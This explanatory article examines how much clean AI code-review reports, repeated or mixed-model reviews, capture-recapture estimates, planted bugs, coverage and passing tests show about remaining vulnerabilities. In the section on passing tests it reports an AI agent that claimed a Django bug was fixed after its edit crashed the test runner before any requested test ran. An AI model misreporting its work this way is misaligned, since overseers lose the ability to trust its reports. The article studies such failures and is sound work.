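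*A Function-Level Vulnerability Score Measures Flag Rate More Than the Model* (Cichoń and Dmitruk, 2026) did this on a larger scale, with 1,000 pairs of functions from before and after a security fix. Claude Opus 4.8 labeled both versions vulnerable in 53% of pairs and both safe in 27%. It labeled both correctly in only 18%. Of the 68 models tested, 64 gave the two versions the same label more often than chance would explain, which suggests that they were responding mainly to the code the versions had in common. However, the models were given each function without the rest of its project, and many functions are vulnerable only because of how other code calls them.

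The bias can also run towards approval. In *Teaching LLMs Program Semantics via Symbolic Execution Traces* (2026), researchers asked 14 models whether programs had certain properties, such as always coming to a stop. The models wrongly answered that the property held 1,069 times and that it didn't 148 times. These counts are not error rates, because they also depend on how many of the programs had the property. In 44% of the wrong approvals, the model had analysed the code but overlooked the particular input or path that broke the property. A reviewer that tends to find fault in one kind of test may therefore not be strict in another.

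### Whether stated confidence helps

Some reviewers give a confidence level with their verdict. This is useful if the model is well calibrated, meaning that about 90% of the verdicts it gives with 90% confidence are right.

In *An Empirical Study of Security Calibration in Large Language Models for Code*, Siddiq, Rahman and Santos (2026) had three models write code and estimate the probability that it was secure, then ran functional tests and attacks on the code. On short, self-contained tasks, average confidence exceeded the share of secure programs by roughly 24 to 47 percentage points, depending on the model. The models did worse on tasks in real repositories, where between 70% and 83% of all their patches were insecure despite a stated confidence of at least 80%.

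Part of that gap comes from the study's definition of "secure". Code that failed its functional tests counted as insecure, but on the short tasks the prompt told the models to assume the code would pass. Still, the models mostly erred by calling insecure code secure.

The probabilities a model assigns to its own words are not much better at warning of errors. *Characterizing Overconfident Failure in LLM-Based Code Generation* (2026) reports that CodeLlama's average confidence in each piece of text was 0.956 for programs that failed their tests and 0.962 for programs that passed.

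These are all older models judging or generating their own code, so a current reviewer may be better calibrated on someone else's. But a confident verdict can be wrong. In AISLE's tests, Qwen3 32B called a piece of OpenBSD code "robust to such scenarios" when it contained a known vulnerability. A confidence level adds little to a clean report unless the product's maker also publishes how often verdicts at that level have been right.

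### What one clean report is worth

The chance that a clean report is wrong depends on the reviewer's recall and on how likely the change was to be vulnerable before review. Suppose 50 out of every 1,000 changes a team makes, or 5%, contain a vulnerability. A reviewer with a recall of 52.5%, the best pull request result in Airbnb's original test, will catch about 26 of them and miss about 24. If it raises no false alarms, the 950 safe changes also get clean reports, so about 24 of the 974 clean reports, or 2.4%, are wrong.

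In general, if p is the probability that a change is vulnerable and r is the reviewer's recall, the remaining risk is

p(1 − r) / (1 − p + p(1 − r))

The clean report in the example cuts the risk roughly in half. That is useful, but it is a much smaller reduction than most people would infer from "no vulnerabilities found". The reviewer would need a recall of about 98% to bring the risk down from 5% to 0.1%.

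None of the benchmarks above measures p, because nearly every change they use has a known bug. A team has to estimate p from its own history, and it will be much higher for a new login system than for a corrected spelling mistake. Recall also varies, and it is often lower for the changes most likely to be vulnerable, so a clean report on those changes is less reassuring. On SecPRBench, Yang and colleagues measured 70% recall for flaws confined to one file and 39% for flaws spread over five or more. If a small change has a 2% chance of containing a single-file vulnerability, a clean report leaves a risk of 0.6%. If a large change has a 15% chance of containing one spread over five or more files, the remaining risk is nearly 10%. The 2% and 15% are assumptions chosen for illustration.

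False alarms make a clean report less reassuring. If f is the probability that the reviewer reports a problem in a safe change, the remaining risk becomes

p(1 − r) / (p(1 − r) + (1 − p)(1 − f))

With f at 30%, only 665 of the 950 safe changes get clean reports, but the same 24 vulnerable ones still do, so the risk rises from 2.4% to 3.4%. If f equals r, the reviewer flags safe and vulnerable changes equally often, and a clean report leaves the risk unchanged at 5%.

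This formula counts every miss as a clean report, but a reviewer can overlook the vulnerability and comment on something else. Grok 4.6 missed 58 of the 265 vulnerabilities in SecPRBench but returned an empty report for only five of them. A better calculation replaces 1 − r with the share of faulty changes that get a clean report, and 1 − f with the share of correct changes that do. The table applies it to three of the tests, each with a starting risk of 5%.

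| Reviewer and test | Clean reports on faulty code | Clean reports on correct or repaired code | Remaining risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 5.5, hardware designs (Mahmud) | 3.5% | 98.2% | 0.2% |
| GPT-4.1, hardware designs (Mahmud) | 1.8% | 41.2% | 0.2% |
| Claude Opus 5.5, SecPRBench (Yang and colleagues) | 2.3% | 14.7% | 0.8% |
| GPT-6 sol, SecPRBench (Yang and colleagues) | 5.3% | 17.4% | 1.6% |
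| Codex Security, SecPRBench (Yang and colleagues) | 27.2% | 45.7% | 3.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8, single functions (Cichoń and Dmitruk) | 29.0% | 44.8% | 3.3% |
| MiniMax M3, SecPRBench (Yang and colleagues) | 20.0% | 24.2% | 4.2% |

A clean report from Opus 5.5 is quite good evidence that code has no vulnerability, but the model rarely gave one, even on repaired code, under a prompt that asked for every plausible failure. Codex Security gives clean reports far more often, and each is weaker evidence. It ran on GPT-5.6 sol, which found 55.8% of the vulnerabilities when run in OpenAI's general coding tool but 47.5% when run in Codex Security, mostly because it more often reported no vulnerabilities there. MiniMax M3 is almost as likely to give a clean report on a vulnerable change as on a repaired one, so its clean reports carry hardly any information.

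The SecPRBench rows probably make clean reports look somewhat less valuable than they are. The repaired changes come from complex, security-critical code and may contain other flaws. Ordinary safe changes would probably get more clean reports, which would lower the remaining risk. For example, if Codex Security returned a clean report on 95% of them, the risk would fall to 1.5%.

### From one change to a whole system

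Small risks add up over many changes, as in Dijkstra's calculation. Each of the 974 changes with a clean report is almost 98% likely to be safe, but a team that merges them all adds about 24 vulnerabilities.

The same thing happens when a reviewer audits a whole codebase at once. Suppose the number of bugs follows a Poisson distribution, a standard model for counts of events with many small, independent chances to occur. If the mean is 20 and the reviewer has a 70% chance of finding each bug, independently of the others, the number of missed bugs also follows a Poisson distribution, with a mean of 20 × 0.3 = 6. The chance that the reviewer has missed none is e^−6, or about 0.25%.

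For a small change with an average of 0.05 bugs, the same reviewer misses an average of 0.015, and the chance that none remain is 98.5%. The reviewer is equally good in both cases, but the codebase has far more bugs for it to miss. To be 95% sure that no bugs remain in the codebase, the team would need a reviewer with a recall of about 99.7%. With the 38.2% recall that Claude Opus 5 achieved in Semgrep's test, a reviewer would miss an average of about 12 bugs in the codebase, and the chance of missing none would be about four in a million.

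Real misses are not independent. A reviewer that fails to understand a system's access rules may miss every bug that involves them. With a recall of 70%, the average number of misses is still six, but the chance of missing none can be much higher than 0.25%. In the most extreme case, the reviewer finds all the bugs 70% of the time and none of them the other 30%, so the chance that it has missed nothing is about 70%. That is still low for a certificate that the code has no bugs.

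Under the Poisson model, if the mean number of bugs and the reviewer's recall are known, the number of bugs the reviewer finds carries no information about the number it misses. An audit leaves an average of six bugs undiscovered whether it lists 14 bugs or none.

An empty list would be very surprising, however. The reviewer should find 14 bugs on average, so the chance that it finds none is e^−14, less than one in a million. An empty list could mean that the code has far fewer bugs than expected or that something went wrong with the audit. Suppose there was only a 1% chance beforehand that the reviewer would fail without warning, perhaps by skipping the main directory. If the estimate of 20 bugs is sound, a clean report raises the probability of such a failure to more than 99.9%. When a large codebase that nobody has audited before gets a clean report, it therefore makes sense to check first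 that the reviewer actually read the code.

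## Repeated reviews, second reviewers and planted bugs

A team that doubts a clean report can run the same review again or give the code to a different model. Each extra clean report lowers the chance that a bug remains, but usually by less than the one before, because reviewers tend to miss the same bugs.

### One vulnerability, a hundred reviews

In 2025 the security researcher Sean Heelan found a vulnerability by hand in ksmbd, the part of the Linux kernel that shares files over a network. If a client with a valid session logged in again, the code could release the memory holding the user's details and then keep using it. *How I used o3 to find CVE-2025-37899* (Heelan, 2025) describes how he tested whether OpenAI's o3 could find the same flaw. He gave it about 3,300 lines of code, told it what type of flaw to look for, and ran the request 100 times.

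o3 found the vulnerability in 8 runs. In 66 it concluded that the code had no bug, and another 28 reports were false alarms. (These counts add up to 102, which the post doesn't explain.) The prompt strongly encouraged o3 to report nothing rather than risk a false alarm, though Heelan had not tested whether that instruction helped.

Models have improved since then, and the best now find most of the vulnerabilities in some benchmarks in a single run. But the experiment still shows how repetition works on a single bug. When the code and prompt stay the same, each run is an independent attempt. If each run has an 8% chance of finding the bug, the chance that n runs all miss it is 0.92^n, so a team would need 36 runs for a 95% chance of finding it. When Heelan gave o3 about 12,000 lines, it found the bug in one run out of 100. At that rate, the team would need about 300 runs.

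A majority vote among the 100 runs would have been that the code had no bugs. Repeated reviews are more useful if the team collects all the findings and checks each one, since one correct finding outweighs any number of clean reports. When Heelan checked the reports on the 12,000 lines, he also found a second vulnerability that he hadn't known about, though there were roughly 50 useless reports for each useful one.

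### Ninety-five vulnerabilities, ten models

A team reviewing its own code doesn't know in advance which bug it is looking for, so it needs to know how repeated reviews perform across many bugs. Simecek, Babayeva and colleagues (2026) measured this in *HoF-Bench*, using 95 published vulnerabilities from eight open-source projects, including OpenSSL and curl. Their company, AISLE, had found these vulnerabilities with its AI tool. They tested ten small, inexpensive models. Each model reviewed the code for each vulnerability four times with "context", a short briefing on what the component does and where outside data enters it, and four times without, for a total of 7,600 reviews. A model got credit only if it identified the right code path, cause, attack condition and impact. A larger model judged the reviews without being shown which model had written them.

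The best model, GPT-5.6 luna, found 65 of the 95 vulnerabilities over four passes. The weakest, Mistral Small 4, found 38 at best. On average, the ten models found about 50 in four passes and about 34 in a single pass. When a model found a vulnerability in any of its four passes, there was a 62% chance that at least one of the others had missed it.

Mixing models helped a little more than repeating one. One pass from each of the four leading models together found 68 vulnerabilities on average, against 65 for four passes of luna, even though the other three models were weaker than luna. Twelve passes split among three inexpensive models found 70 vulnerabilities for $66, while luna's four passes cost $128. Cloudflare, which runs its own AI vulnerability searches, has also noticed that different models find different shares of the bugs in the same target.

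Together, the forty passes with context found 84 of the 95 vulnerabilities, and every model missed the other 11. Nine of those were in C code, and the shared misses included subtle errors in how curl keeps track of certificate checks. Simecek and colleagues suspect that in large C programs the evidence for a bug often lies outside the files the model sees. Without context, all the models missed the same 16. Context otherwise made little difference, but it produced about a quarter more findings to check.

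These results come from a company that sells AI vulnerability detection. The test also makes the models look better than they would in ordinary use, because they received the one to seven files to analyse, including the vulnerable one, and didn't have to search the project. Narrowing down the code can help a lot. In Semgrep's *Needles and haystacks*, all three frontier models identified the bug when they received the code one function at a time, but with whole files, Claude Opus 4.6 and Qwen 3.6 each succeeded on the cases where the other failed.

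The benchmark also contains only vulnerabilities that an AI had already found. Suppose a codebase has 100 bugs, and any AI reviewer has a 60% chance of finding each of the 50 easy ones but only a 2% chance for each of the 50 hard ones. The first reviewer finds 31 bugs on average, 30 of them easy. If those 31 become a benchmark, a second reviewer will score about 58% on it, although it finds only 31% of the bugs in the whole codebase. Some benchmarks add a second filter. *Will It Mythos?* (swelljoe, 2026) uses nine bugs that Anthropic's Mythos had found, and kept each one only after another model, Claude Opus 4.7, could recognise it when pointed straight at it.

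However, the vulnerabilities in OpenSSL and curl had survived years of human review and automated testing, so they may be harder to find than average. Larger models would also probably find more of them.

### Why reviewers miss the same bugs

Multiplying miss rates can underestimate how many vulnerabilities repeated reviews will miss, because the reviews tend to miss the same ones. In HoF-Bench, an average pass missed about 61 of the 95 vulnerabilities, or 64%. If passes were independent, four of them would all miss about 16 vulnerabilities (0.64^4, or 17%). An average model's four passes actually all missed about 45. Forty independent passes would have missed practically none, but the forty actual passes all missed 11.

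Much of the difference arises because some bugs are harder to find than others. Suppose half of all bugs are easy, and each review has a 90% chance of finding any one of them. The other half are hard, and the chance is 10%. The first review finds 50% of the bugs on average, but nine out of ten of those it misses are hard, so a second review finds only 18% of what is left. After four reviews, about 33% of the bugs remain, whereas multiplying four miss rates of 50% would give an estimate of 6%.

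If a change has a 5% chance of containing one of these bugs and the reviewer raises no false alarms, one clean report cuts the risk to 2.6% and four cut it to 1.7%. Multiplying the miss rates as if the reviews were independent would understate the risk after four reports, at 0.3%.

A model can have a blind spot for a particular bug, separate from how hard the bug is in general. Vidoc Security's *We reproduced Anthropic's Mythos findings with public models* describes a bug in the OpenBSD operating system that Claude Opus 4.6 found in all three runs and GPT-5.4 in none. Running GPT-5.4 again would have added little, but a single run of Opus would have exposed the bug. Simecek and colleagues found the same tendency statistically. Repeated passes agreed more often than independent trials would, even after adjusting for each vulnerability's difficulty and each model's strength.

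Different reviewers can also miss the same bug because they are given the same instructions and code. If a repository's instructions or a context hint wrongly rules out a type of attack, every model that reads it may dismiss the same vulnerability. A second model also doesn't help much if the evidence is in a repository that neither model can open.

### Eighty agents and a flaw that didn't exist

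Shared assumptions can also make reviewers agree on a bug that isn't there. *Refute-or-Promote* (Agarwal, 2026) describes how more than 80 AI agents searched OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, for vulnerabilities. They endorsed what looked like a serious flaw in the code that decrypts messages. An attacker could supposedly send altered messages and work out the protected contents from small differences in how the program responded. Ten agents assigned to check the claim all confirmed it.

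Another agent then compiled OpenSSL and ran three test cases. The program returned identical values in both cases that used a wrong key, so an attacker would have seen no difference between them. The agents had all assumed that a message with valid padding (the filler added before encryption) would yield the right key. That is true only of the original message, and an attacker would send altered ones.

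Agarwal's agents also made the opposite mistake, unanimously rejecting a real overflow in lcms2, a colour management library, because triggering it seemed to need a 174-megabyte file that no attacker could plausibly deliver. An agent asked instead to search for other ways of triggering the overflow found one that needed only 4.8 kilobytes. The flaw now has an entry in the public register of vulnerabilities, CVE-2026-41254.

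These are a few striking cases from one person's project, so they can't show how often unanimous reviewers are wrong. Agarwal also cites a 2025 paper by Kim and colleagues, which found that when two language models both get a question wrong, they give the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. The paper also found that more capable models make more similar errors. Agreement between models is therefore weak evidence that code is vulnerable or that it is safe.

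A second review is worth more if it differs from the first in some way, such as the model or the method. In another of Agarwal's searches, a model from a different company found three bugs that the original model family had missed, and mistakes in 3 of the 19 fixes those models had approved. In the OpenSSL case, running the code for a few minutes settled a question that more reading had made worse.

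### Estimating the bugs that nobody found

When reviewers do find bugs, the overlap between their lists can give a rough idea of how many bugs none of them found. Biologists use this method, called capture-recapture, to estimate fish populations. They catch some fish, mark and release them, and see what share of the next catch is marked.

Suppose reviewer A finds 20 bugs and reviewer B finds 15, with 10 on both lists. B found half of A's bugs. If B also found half of all the bugs, the code has about 30. Together the reviewers have listed 25, so about five remain. In general, the estimated number of bugs in the code is A's count times B's count, divided by the number on both lists.

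In November 2026 the security company Echo published a test of Claude Mythos 5.1, GPT-5.6 Sol and GLM-5.3 on the same three open-source projects. According to Mitchell (2026), in *AI vulnerability models find almost no common flaws*, the models produced 446 findings, which Echo cut to 121 distinct issues by removing repeats, false positives, documented behaviour and code that an attacker could not reach. Of these issues, 100 were each found by only one model, 20 by two models, and one by all three.

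A formula by the statistician Anne Chao extends capture-recapture to several reviewers. If t is the number of reviewers, f1 the number of issues on exactly one list, and f2 the number on exactly two, the estimated number on no list is

((t − 1) / t) × f1² / (2 × f2)

For Echo's test, that is (2/3) × 100² / (2 × 20), or about 167. Adding the 121 known issues gives a total of about 288. By that estimate, the three models together found 42% of the issues, and an average model found 17%.

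Suppose there are N issues and each has the same chance p of appearing on each of the t lists. The expected number on exactly one list is N × t × p × (1 − p)^(t−1), and the expected number on exactly two is N × (t(t − 1)/2) × p² × (1 − p)^(t−2). Substituting these for f1 and f2 in the formula gives N × (1 − p)^t, which is exactly the expected number on no list. If some issues are harder to find than others, the true number is higher than the estimate. Statisticians therefore treat Chao's estimate as a lower bound, and would usually read Echo's figures as "at least 167".

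That reading assumes that the 100 issues found by only one model are real. False alarms are likely to appear on only one list, and the formula squares f1, so they inflate the result quickly. Echo tried to remove them, but it doesn't have a working attack for every issue that remained. It sent 55 findings rated High or Critical to automated testing, which confirmed 31 as High. Some of the other 24 may be real but less serious. Help Net Security's *Most of the bugs Claude Mythos found have never been checked* describes a much larger check, in which outside firms confirmed 1,726 (91%) of 1,900 vulnerabilities reported by an earlier version of Mythos.

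The table shows how Echo's result changes if either rate applies to the 100 single-model issues and the other 21 are all real.

| Real issues among the 100 | Estimated number unseen | Estimated total |
|---|---|---|
| 100 (all of them) | 167 | 288 |
| 91 (the rate in the outside check of Mythos) | 138 | 250 |
| 56 (the rate at which Echo confirmed High severity) | 52 | 129 |

Findings that appear only once deserve suspicion. *Snyk VulnBench JavaScript 1.0* (Tal, Kloos and colleagues, 2026) ran each AI scan five times and compared the results with those of a conventional scanner. Claude reported 134 of the 158 findings it shared with the scanner in all five runs. Of the 161 findings that models reported but the scanner did not, 80 appeared in only one run. Some of those may be real bugs that the scanner missed, but we can't assume that they all are.

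Two models may also describe the same issue so differently that it is counted as two. If ten pairs of Echo's single-model issues were really ten issues that two models each found, f1 would fall to 80, f2 would rise to 30, and the estimate of unseen issues would drop from 167 to 71.

The formula also assumes that reviewers are about equally good and don't specialise. If one finds far more issues than the others, or if each looks for different things, the lists overlap less and the estimate comes out too high. Both effects may be present, since Mythos found the most issues overall but GPT-5.6 Sol found the most in one of the projects. Shared blind spots make the lists overlap more, so the estimate comes out too low. Even if all the assumptions hold, chance gives a 95% range for the total of roughly 210 to 420. The published counts pool three projects, so they don't show how many issues remain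 in any one of them.

So 167 isn't a reliable lower bound. The number of unseen issues could well be closer to 50, but under any of these corrections the models missed a substantial number.

Capture-recapture can't estimate how many bugs the code has from several clean reports. If no reviewer finds anything, f1 and f2 (the numbers of bugs found by exactly one and exactly two reviewers) are both zero, and there is no overlap to measure.

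### Planting bugs to test the reviewer

A team with only clean reports can still test the reviewer. It plants known bugs in a copy of the code, runs the same review on the copy, and counts how many the reviewer catches. If the team plants P bugs and the reviewer finds q of them along with n real ones, the estimated number of real bugs is

n × P / q

For example, if a reviewer finds 16 of 20 planted bugs and 8 real ones, the code probably had about 10 real bugs, 2 of which the reviewer missed.

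If the reviewer finds 16 planted bugs and no real ones, the formula gives an estimate of zero real bugs. The code could still have bugs, since a reviewer with 80% recall could easily miss one or two. But the team now has a measurement of the reviewer's recall on its own code. If recall is 80%, a clean report cuts a 5% risk of a bug to about 1%.

Twenty planted bugs give only a rough measurement. Finding 16 of them is consistent with a recall from about 58% to 92%. To be 95% confident that recall is at least 98%, a team would need the reviewer to find all of 149 planted bugs.

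Planting bugs is also a good way to discover that a review never took place. The largest example of the method so far is the AI Cyber Challenge, a competition run by DARPA, the US military's research agency. In the 2025 final, seven teams' automated systems searched for vulnerabilities that the organisers had placed in real open-source projects. *SoK: DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge (AIxCC)* (Zhang, Park and colleagues, 2026) reports that the winning system silently failed on every challenge from poi, a Java library with seven vulnerabilities to find. The organisers recorded only regular signals that the system was running. On code without planted bugs, a user could easily have mistaken that for a clean result.

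DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025) reports that the seven systems in the final together found 54 of the 63 planted vulnerabilities (86%), compared with 37% in the semifinal a year earlier. In *FuzzingBrain V2* (2026), Sheng, Chen and colleagues report that the winner found 29 of the 40 planted vulnerabilities in C and C++ code. Their own later system found 36, but they told it which test program and error detector to use for each one. Anthropic's Claude Code found 26 with the same information and up to two hours of human guidance per challenge.

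The systems also found 25 real vulnerabilities that nobody had planted, by Zhang and colleagues' count. The seeding formula then gives 25 × 63 / 54, or about 29 real vulnerabilities in total. That would leave only four undiscovered in 54 million lines of code, which is very hard to believe. Outside firms confirmed 1,726 of the vulnerabilities Mythos reported, across 281 open-source projects, an average of about six per project, and they had checked only a small part of its reports.

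The formula goes wrong because it assumes that planted bugs are as hard to find as real ones. Most of the planted bugs in the competition were handmade imitations of past vulnerabilities, so they resembled flaws that people already knew how to find. Zhang and colleagues found 34 of the 63 by fuzzing alone (running a program on huge numbers of generated inputs and watching for crashes). The organisers had made some easy on purpose to test how well the systems repaired them. A few were backdoors labelled with the word "flag".

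A reviewer could also tell from the size of a code change whether it contained a planted vulnerability. Changes with one were between 163 and 1,407 lines long, while those without one ran from 3,200 lines to over a million. Each vulnerability had to cause a crash or other abnormal behaviour that a machine could detect. A missing ownership check, like the one on the invoice page, would usually not meet that requirement, because it produces a normal-looking page with the wrong customer's data on it.

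A reviewer may also miss a planted bug because it is harder to find than it looks, or for reasons unrelated to the reviewer's ability. In the competition, one project needed about a terabyte of disk space and probably crashed some of the systems. In another, a shallow bug kept halting the program before the search could reach deeper ones. These failures still count because a team relies on the whole system, not only on the model's ability to read code.

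A team can make the targets more realistic by putting back bugs it has fixed in the past, much as Airbnb's test used code from just before each fix. These bugs came from the team's own mistakes in its own code, and nobody designed them to be found. But like Airbnb's test, this method can't include bugs that nobody has found yet.

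## What passing tests and high coverage show

Many AI reviewers and coding agents can run a project's tests, and they often cite "all tests pass" or a coverage figure as evidence that code is correct. Coverage is the share of a program's lines, branches or conditions that a set of tests executes. A passing test shows that the program gave an acceptable answer for one input, and coverage shows which code ran during the tests.

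Both claims assume that the tests ran. *When Passing Checks Do Not Establish Completion* (Gao, 2026) describes an agent that edited Django, a web framework, and left an undefined name in a function that the test runner also uses. The runner crashed before it reached either of the requested tests, but the agent still reported the bug as fixed. The runner's output, including the number of tests it ran, is better evidence than an agent's summary.

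### What coverage counts

Suppose the online shop finally adds a check to its invoice page. Visitors should see an invoice if they are logged in and either own the order or work for the shop:

logged_in and (owner or staff)

Line coverage counts the lines that tests execute. A single test in which the owner opens the invoice executes the line with the check. Branch coverage also requires a test in which the check denies someone access.

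The check contains three conditions, which makes eight combinations of true and false. Testing all eight is easy here, but the number doubles with each extra condition. The aviation industry therefore uses modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC), which requires tests to show that each condition can change the outcome by itself. Four tests are enough for the invoice page:

| Logged in | Owner | Staff | Should see the invoice |
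|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | no | yes |
| no | yes | no | no |
| yes | no | no | no |
| yes | no | yes | yes |

*Coverage Is Not Strongly Correlated with Test Suite Effectiveness* (Inozemtseva and Holmes, 2014) reports that the DO-178B standard requires modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC) for the most critical software in an aircraft.

But if the programmer forgets the brackets, the page admits anyone marked as staff, even if their login has expired, because most languages evaluate "and" before "or". All four tests still pass, and they satisfy MC/DC for the faulty line too. A test with an expired staff login would expose the bug, but MC/DC doesn't require that test.

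Coverage tools also can't detect missing code. The original invoice page had no ownership check, so its tests could reach 100% on every coverage measure without anyone noticing the omission.

Branch coverage is also limited because it treats each branch separately. Suppose a function contains 30 "if" statements in a row, and each can go either way regardless of the others. Two tests cover every branch, one with all the conditions true and one with all of them false. But there are 2^30 paths through the function, or about 1.07 billion, and the tests cover only two of them. If the function fails only when the third condition is true and the twentieth is false, both tests pass.

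Even running every path may not expose a bug. The averaging function has only one path, so a test that averages 2 and 4 gives it full coverage without revealing the overflow.

### A search that failed on very large arrays

Java's standard library contained the same overflow for years. Its binary search looked for a value in a sorted array by checking the middle element, discarding the half that could not contain the value, and repeating. Bloch, who wrote the code, explains in *Extra, Extra* (2006) that it calculated the middle position as (low + high) / 2, where low and high mark the ends of the part still to be searched.

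Java stores these positions in 32 bits, which allows numbers up to 2,147,483,647. In an array of 1.5 billion elements, the first midpoint is position 749,999,999. If the value being searched for lies in the upper half, low becomes 750,000,000 while high stays at 1,499,999,999. Their sum exceeds the limit and wraps round to a negative number. Halving it gives −1,022,483,648, and the program fails when it tries to read that position.

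Two searches of an array containing 10, 20 and 30 run every line of this code and take every branch. A search for 20 succeeds immediately. A search for 25 moves right, then left, and then stops without finding anything. Together, the searches also satisfy MC/DC, because each decision has only one condition.

The bug appears only with arrays of roughly a billion elements or more, and Bloch says it was in the library for "nine years or so" before it broke someone's program. Jon Bentley's 1986 book *Programming Pearls* had the same bug in a binary search that he had proved correct and tested. Arrays that large were inconceivable when the book was written, but common at Google by 2006.

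One fix is to calculate low + (high − low) / 2, which can't overflow here. The faulty and corrected versions return the same answers on small arrays, so no number of tests on arrays that size can distinguish them. Bloch's first fix for C and C++ was also wrong, because it relied on an overflow whose result the C standard leaves undefined. He corrected it in 2008 after a reader pointed this out.

### Whether higher coverage catches more bugs

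Inozemtseva and Holmes studied how closely coverage tracks the ability to catch bugs. They drew 31,000 random sets of tests from the existing tests of five Java programs and judged each set by mutation testing, which plants bugs to see whether tests catch them. A tool makes many copies of a program, called mutants, each with one small change, such as "size > 0" to "size > 1". A mutant is "killed" if a test fails on it, and the mutation score is the share of mutants that the tests kill.

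Sets with higher coverage killed more mutants. The rank correlation was 0.79 to 0.95, where 1 would mean that coverage and mutants killed put the sets in the same order. But larger sets cover more code and kill more mutants. When the researchers compared only sets with the same number of tests, the correlation always fell. It dropped to about zero for Joda Time, a date library, but stayed between 0.46 and 0.85 for Apache POI, which handles Microsoft documents. The type of coverage made little difference, even though one type was stricter than MC/DC. Inozemtseva and Holmes concluded that coverage is useful for finding poorly tested code but should not be a quality target.

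Holmes later disputed this method in a paper with Chen, Gopinath and others, *Revisiting the Relationship Between Fault Detection, Test Adequacy Criteria, and Test Set Size* (2020). They argue that programmers write tests to exercise behaviour, not to reach a certain number of tests. If a coverage report prompts someone to add ten tests and one of them finds a bug, a comparison that holds the number of tests fixed leaves out much of the benefit.

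In their own comparison on 231 real bugs, Chen and colleagues built sets of tests by adding only tests that increased coverage. These sets caught more bugs than random sets of the same size. Choosing tests by the mutants they killed worked no better than choosing them by coverage until the tests had covered everything they could. After that, adding tests that killed more mutants still increased the number of bugs caught.

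Raising coverage is therefore a reasonable way to find bugs, but a high figure is weak evidence that none remain. A mutation score is better evidence because it measures how many deliberate changes to the code make a test fail, while coverage measures only how much of the code the tests run. Suppose a tool changes the binary search to continue while `low < high` instead of `low <= high`. The searches for 20 and 25 still return the same answers, so both tests pass and the mutant survives despite full branch coverage. A test that searches for 30 would fail and kill the mutant, because the changed code stops before it checks the last element.

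Some surviving mutants behave exactly like the original program, and no algorithm can identify all such mutants, so people have to inspect the survivors. A mutation score also measures only how well the tests detect the kinds of fault the tool plants. Tests on small arrays could kill every mutant that differs from the original on those arrays and still not expose the overflow.

### Where the expected answers come from

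A test needs an oracle, which is a way to decide whether the output is right. A crash is an easy oracle because programs should almost never crash. For most other behaviour, someone has to work out the right answer, which is often difficult. Researchers call this difficulty the oracle problem.

An AI that writes tests from the code may also take the expected results from the code. Suppose it tests the original invoice page by requesting order 123 as the wrong customer. The invoice appears, so the AI writes a test that expects it to appear. The test passes, adds coverage, and makes the vulnerability look intentional. When someone later adds the ownership check, the test fails.

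Konstantinou, Degiovanni and Papadakis (2024), in *Can we find bugs using LLM-generated oracles?*, tested four models on code from 24 Java projects. The expected answers the models wrote mostly reflected what the code did, even when the code was wrong. Meaningful names in the tests improved the models' accuracy by up to 15.4%, presumably because names hint at what the programmer intended. These models are older, but later work on AI-written tests found a similar problem.

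In *On the Risks of using LLM-Generated Tests for Regression Testing*, Charoosaei, Richter and Papadakis (2026) planted small faults in 145 pull requests from three Python projects, choosing faults that the projects' own tests missed. They gave a model the old code and the faulty new code, asked it for a test that covered the changed lines, and let it revise the test up to six times until the test passed. Between 8% and 17% of the tests enforced the fault by passing on the faulty code and failing on the correct code. Only 2.4% to 4.8% revealed the fault.

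Even fewer tests would reveal the fault in ordinary use, because many test-writing tools are built on the assumption that the code is right, and they discard or repair any test that fails. Charoosaei and colleagues kept the failing tests so that they could count them. After several later changes to the projects, 83% to 91% of the fault-enforcing tests still passed only on the faulty code. The faults were artificial, so the rates for real bugs may differ.

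The newsletter essay *Testing can show the presence of bugs but not the absence* states that tests can miss bugs but can't raise false alarms. That is true only if the tests' expected answers are right. A fault-enforcing test, which expects the buggy behavior, raises a false alarm when someone fixes the bug.

One remedy is to write a test's expected results from a specification without looking at the code. Ma (2026) tried this in *From Business Requirements to Test Assertions* with five models and ten real bugs. The models' expected results agreed more closely with the written requirement than with the program, although the results varied widely. But each requirement described exactly the behaviour the bug had broken, because Ma wrote it by studying the fix, which most teams can't do for bugs they haven't found.

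Even with a good specification, the AI has to choose inputs that would expose a fault. *TestSuiteBench* (Egashira, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues, 2026) gave coding agents detailed specifications of 165 applications and asked them to write a complete set of tests for each. The researchers ran each set on a correct version of the application and on an average of 74 mutants, each of which broke one requirement. In a separate task, the agents wrote the applications themselves.

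| Model | Tests that pass on the correct version | Mutants killed | Existing tests passed by the model's own application |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 96.1% | 55.5% | 91.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 94.3% | 50.1% | 92.7% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 88.2% | 37.9% | 86.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 94.4% | 37.7% | 86.9% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 78.1% | 28.6% | 66.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 74.1% | 19.3% | 65.4% |

The best models rarely wrote tests that expected a wrong answer, but they tested many requirements poorly. One specification required a command to accept several file paths, and a mutant ignored all but the first. GPT-5.6 Sol's test supplied only one path, so the mutant passed, while Opus 5's test supplied two and caught it. Giving the agents a working copy of the application did not improve their mutation scores, which suggests that they had trouble choosing inputs rather than working out the right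 answers.

A mutation score can replace recall in the formula for how much a clean report lowers the risk of a bug. If a program has a 5% chance of containing a bug, and Opus 5's tests would catch 55.5% of such bugs, passing all the tests lowers that chance to about 2.3%. Real bugs may be easier to catch than these mutants, because Egashira and colleagues designed each mutant to break as little as possible. However, an agent that writes both the program and its tests may misread the specification the same way both times, in which case the faulty code will pass.

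### Patches that passed and were still wrong

SWE-bench Verified, a widely used benchmark for coding agents, contains 500 real issues from Python projects. An agent writes a patch for each issue, and the benchmark counts the issue as solved if the patch passes the project's tests. In *SWE-ABS*, Yu, Cao and colleagues (2026) checked 11,041 patches that had passed, all from the 30 leading agents at the time. Where the original tests never ran code around a fix, they wrote tests for that code. They also had a model write plausible but wrong patches that passed the existing tests, then wrote further tests to reject those patches.

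The stronger tests rejected 2,184 patches, or about one in five. The top agent's score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%. In one case, Django had to give a database password to another program that accepts only text. The original test used the password "secret". Twenty-five patches passed that test but failed when the password was a number, because they did not convert the number to text.

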